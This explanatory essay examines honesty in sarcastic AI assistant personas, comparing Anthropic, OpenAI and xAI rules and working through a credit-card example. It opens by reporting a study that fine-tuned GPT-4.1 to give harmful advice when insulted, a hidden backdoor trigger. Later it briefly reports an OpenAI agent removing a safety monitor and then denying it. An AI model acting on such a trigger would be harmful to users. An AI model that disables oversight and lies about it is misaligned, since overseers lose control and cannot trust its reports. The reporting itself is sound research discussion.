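The same researchers showed that a dangerous habit can be hidden in a similar way to the harmless facts about crows. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. With 2,000 such stories, the harmful advice became much more common.

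The 16% may be too high, since a model with no tendency to harm users can also give in to an angry one. In a stricter test, with fixed questions and an insult unrelated to the advice, the model trained on 100 bad stories almost never recommended the unsafe option. The model trained on 2,000 did so in 8% to 64% of its answers, depending on the scenario. This trigger is a particular concern for edgy assistants, because people are probably more likely to insult a chatbot that insults them first.

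The stories were artificial, and the habits were weaker in another model, for which the researchers diluted the stories with ordinary text. Still, the experiments show that a developer can thoroughly test an assistant's default manner and miss a fault that appears only when the assistant is sarcastic.

Testing a random sample of conversations may miss a fault that appears in only one persona. Suppose 1% of conversations use a sarcastic persona, and a fault appears in 10% of those and nowhere else. A developer who checked 200 random conversations would see about two sarcastic ones and have an 82% chance of missing the fault. If all 200 were sarcastic, the fault would appear in about 20. But a developer who tested only the sarcastic persona couldn't tell whether a habit had spread to people who never chose that persona, as the goblin habit did.

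## How developers try to keep a joking assistant honest

Developers can write rules about what an assistant may say as a joke and design its answers so users can tell when it is joking. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts. Their rules on honesty are general, so applying them to sarcasm takes some interpretation.

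### Anthropic: both speakers have to know

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty for the company's model Claude than most people set for themselves. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. But the standard applies only to sincere assertions, which Anthropic defines as genuine first-person claims that something is true. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which "both speakers know" are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Anthropic's examples include persuasive essays, brainstorming, and roles or lies that the user has asked for.

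Sarcasm fits the definition of a performative assertion when the user recognizes it. The jokes that cause over-belief are the ones the user misses, and these fit neither that definition nor the definition of a sincere assertion, because the user doesn't know the model is joking and the model didn't put the claim forward as true.

Other rules in the constitution partly fill this gap. Claude should never try to create a false impression, even through selective emphasis or implication. A joke that misleads by accident wouldn't break this rule, because it covers only deliberate deception. Claude should also avoid conveying more confidence than it has. This rule fits better because a deadpan exaggeration sounds certain whatever its purpose.

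Anthropic also discusses a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without adding that tarot may not predict anything, because the context makes clear that Claude is describing the card's meaning within tarot, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of the practice. A sarcastic answer could also rely on context, but less safely, because it can switch between joking and seriousness from one sentence to the next, while the assumption about tarot holds for the whole answer.

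Businesses that build products on Claude may give it a persona with its own name and personality, but they must not make it give users false information that could deceive them. A business therefore couldn't use the persona to excuse a false claim.

### OpenAI: a reasonable expectation of truth

OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency is one of the five values, and that OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Style should now adapt to what people prefer.

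Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear. This matters for the Cynical preset because the word describes an outlook as well as a tone. Someone who picks it and asks whether charities waste donations should get the usual assessment in sharper words, not a gloomier conclusion.

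The October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) contains a rule called "Do not lie". It covers untrue statements and deliberately leaving out information that would change the user's understanding. The edition lets users and developers override the rule, but only explicitly. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies them. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth".

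In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the current edition remains similar in philosophy and practice, and that users can still explicitly override rules of this kind. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older satire example has the same weakness, because its user asked for invented statistics and so knows they are invented. Someone who picks Cynical and asks about taxes has asked only for sarcasm.

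Anthropic's test depends on what the particular user knows, while OpenAI's depends on what a user could reasonably expect. If someone takes a wildly absurd joke literally, the model hasn't lied by OpenAI's standard, but by Anthropic's standard the joke wasn't performative, because the user didn't know it was a joke. OpenAI's 2025 rule also protects third parties, which could include people who see a screenshot of the answer, while Anthropic's refers to anyone Claude is interacting with.

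In practice the model decides under either rule, because it has to predict what the user will understand as it writes the answer, and it may have only one short question to go on. A written rule doesn't guarantee the behavior. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

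### xAI: instructions about where opinions come from

After the "tell it like it is" episode of July 2025, xAI addressed a different problem in Grok 4. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "your independent analysis" (Willison, 2025). This is a rule about sincere assertions, because it concerns where Grok's stated views should come from.

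An unofficial copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also lets the model ignore a user's required format for a subjective political question if that format would force a partisan answer. A user who demanded a one-line sneer at one party might get a proper answer instead. Neither instruction defines a joke or covers what Grok should do when a user doesn't recognize one.

Outsiders also cannot assume that these lines still apply. xAI updated its public collection of prompts by hand, a process that Willison called inadequate. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI's collection.

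### A number, an exaggeration and an insult

Suppose a user owes $5,000 on a credit card at 24% annual interest and pays only the minimum. The user asks a cynical assistant if that is a problem, and it replies, "That's about $100 a month in interest. At this rate you'll be done in forty years. A true financial genius."

The $100 figure is a sincere assertion under both companies' rules because the user asked about money and nothing about the figure suggests a joke. It is also correct, since 5,000 × 0.24 ÷ 12 = 100. The persona would not excuse a wrong figure such as $300.

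The forty-year claim is harder to classify. If the minimum payment is 1% of the balance plus that month's interest, and never less than $25, the debt will last about twenty years. A user who knows roughly how credit cards work may take "forty years" as an exaggeration, but one who doesn't will probably take it as a forecast, especially right after an exact dollar figure. Under Anthropic's definitions, the sentence is performative for the first user but neither performative nor sincere for the second.

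The sentence is more clearly misleading under OpenAI's 2025 wording, even if some users would realize the number is false. A person who asks about a debt can reasonably expect a plausible number of years to be true, and choosing a sarcastic preset isn't an explicit request for false numbers. If the sentence said "a thousand years" instead of forty, it would be acceptable under both rules.

Calling a user "a true financial genius" for paying only the minimum on a credit card is literally false, but hardly anyone would take it as praise. The joke sincerely implies that paying the minimum is a bad plan, so Anthropic's ban on misleading implications applies and the criticism has to be fair. It is fair at 24% interest, but if the card charged no interest for the first year, the same joke could push the user into a worse decision without containing any false sincere statement.

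Whether an insult is acceptable depends on whether the user wants it. Anthropic tells Claude to ignore a business's instructions to demean users "in ways they would not want". Someone who chose a cynical assistant presumably wants some teasing, while a customer at a bank's help desk probably does not.

### Marking jokes and keeping facts apart

Developers have at least five practical ways to help users who can't tell what is serious. Companies document some of these in part:

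| Measure | What companies document |
|---|---|
| Mark jokes explicitly | Nothing for sarcastic assistants, so only a proposal |
| Keep facts in plain sentences | OpenAI keeps the personality out of code and drafts, but not out of ordinary answers |
| Drop the persona for serious subjects | OpenAI describes Cynical as direct "when it matters", without listing subjects |
| Let users ask if a statement was serious | Anthropic relies on direct questions in its tarot example |
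| Test each persona separately | OpenAI checked its 2025 presets for sycophancy, but accuracy tests for each are only a proposal |

No study appears to have tested any of the first four on a sarcastic assistant, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Labels reduced belief in satirical posts, but each label covered a whole post. In an assistant's answer, the model would have to select which sentences to mark. Suppose that 15 of the 20 jokes in the running example are obvious and the other five could pass as fact. A reader who catches the 15 but believes the five has a Brier score of about 0.12. Marking those five would lower it to 0.08, the score of a reader who catches all 20, while marking only the obvious jokes would leave it unchanged and annoy the reader.

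The model would therefore need to detect the jokes that people find hardest to spot. Mistakes would also do more harm than they do now, because readers who are used to labels may assume that every unlabeled sentence is serious.

An assistant that keeps facts and jokes in separate sentences doesn't need labels. The answer about the credit card could read, "The interest is about $100 a month, and at the minimum payment the debt will last about twenty years. Your bank sends its love." The user still gets a sarcastic remark, and both numbers are right.

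OpenAI promises "Concrete guidance alongside the snark" from its Cynical personality, which fits this design. It describes Quirky in nearly the opposite way, as giving "Real answers, wrapped in imaginative framing instead of dry exposition".

Separating jokes from facts probably helps users find the facts more than it helps users believe them. In the German supplement video, a sourced fact soon restored the trust that a joke had reduced, but according to Bitterly and Schweitzer's model, a nearby joke can still cast doubt on the facts. Strict separation also makes it harder to explain things through jokes.

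### Dropping the persona for serious questions

A developer could also turn the sarcasm off for medical, legal, financial and breaking-news questions. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec already contained guidance for the first three. OpenAI told the model to give information with a short disclaimer and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. That guidance covered the content of the answer, so a model could follow it and still be sarcastic.

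The guidance on mental health ruled out a judgmental or dismissive tone, which leaves little room for sarcasm. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable rule for breaking news, although early reports are often wrong and Grok's false posts about the Texas flood show how quickly a provocative assistant can add to the confusion.

The hard part is recognizing a serious question. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user is fretting because somebody read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Cynical personality jokes that people "ghost their own laundry longer than that", but also reassures the user that the silence doesn't reflect on their worth. That reply suits a mildly nervous person but might not suit someone in real distress who typed the same words.

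Suppose a model is meant to drop its sarcastic persona for serious questions but sometimes misjudges which ones are serious. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 are serious. The model answers 90 of those plainly and the other ten sarcastically, and it also drops the persona for 45 of the 900 light questions. Those 45 plain answers are merely dull. The ten sarcastic answers are a bigger problem, because users who have learned that the assistant turns serious when it matters may conclude that these questions aren't serious.

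A trained persona is harder to drop than a prompted one because some of its habits may remain in the plain answers, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did.

### Asking the assistant, and testing it

A developer could require a joking assistant to answer plainly whenever a user sincerely asks, "Are you serious?" This takes almost no work for the developer and doesn't interrupt the jokes. Anthropic has a similar rule that a business can't have a Claude persona claim to be human when a user directly and sincerely asks.

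Letting users ask whether the assistant is joking mostly helps those who doubt a true statement, because users who believe a joke see no reason to ask. The assistant's answer may also be unreliable, as Grok's shifting excuses for its July 2025 posts showed.

A chatbot may repeat other people's jokes about itself as fact. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) relays xAI's explanation of one such case. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme that called it MechaHitler. A button that asks the model to check a claim against sources would be more useful than an explanation of why the assistant wrote it, since a user who is told that a debt will last forty years needs to know whether that is true.

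Developers can check for honesty themselves by testing each persona separately. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty, factuality and personality. Running these tests under each personality preset would show whether the Cynical preset breaks the honesty rules more often than the Default one. No such comparison appears to be public.

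The number of tests grows quickly as developers add style settings. ChatGPT has seven base styles, counting Default, and four extra controls for things like warmth and emoji. If each control had three positions, there would be 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. A developer needs about 680 questions per persona to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%, and about 3,800 for a drop to 88%. Asking every persona the same questions usually reduces these numbers.

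Running thousands of questions through a model is inexpensive, so a developer could test the seven base styles and a few extreme combinations. Grading the answers is harder, because AI judges have mistaken mockery of a bad idea for support. The results also go out of date. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI changed GPT-6 on October 29 to make it more concise and less flattering for users of its free and Go plans, so a test from September might not describe the assistant those users have now.

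### The case for leaving the jokes alone

People who enjoy a sarcastic assistant can object that explaining a joke ruins it and that adults may choose the tone they like. Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid excessive disclaimers and condescension about users' ability to handle information. On its podcast, OpenAI described tone, style and personality as defaults, unlike rules that nobody can override.

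The objection holds for labels on obvious jokes, which help almost no one. It is much weaker against the other measures, because choosing a tone doesn't mean accepting false beliefs. Anthropic defines deception in terms of false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Someone who picks the Cynical tone has agreed to jokes about their debt, but has hardly agreed to be misled about how long it will last.

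Users also have little information about accuracy when they choose a personality. They can find out in a minute whether Cynical is funny, but they can't find out whether it makes more mistakes than Default until somebody publishes the error rates. People who see an answer in a screenshot didn't choose the personality at all.

Developers can often protect users who might take a joke literally by making the exaggeration bigger, without having to explain the joke. Saying that something will last "forty years" needs a label because it could be true, but "until the sun burns out" doesn't, and it is at least as funny. The humor becomes somewhat less dry, since deadpan works by staying close to the truth, but an assistant could keep deadpan for subjects where a misunderstanding would do little harm.
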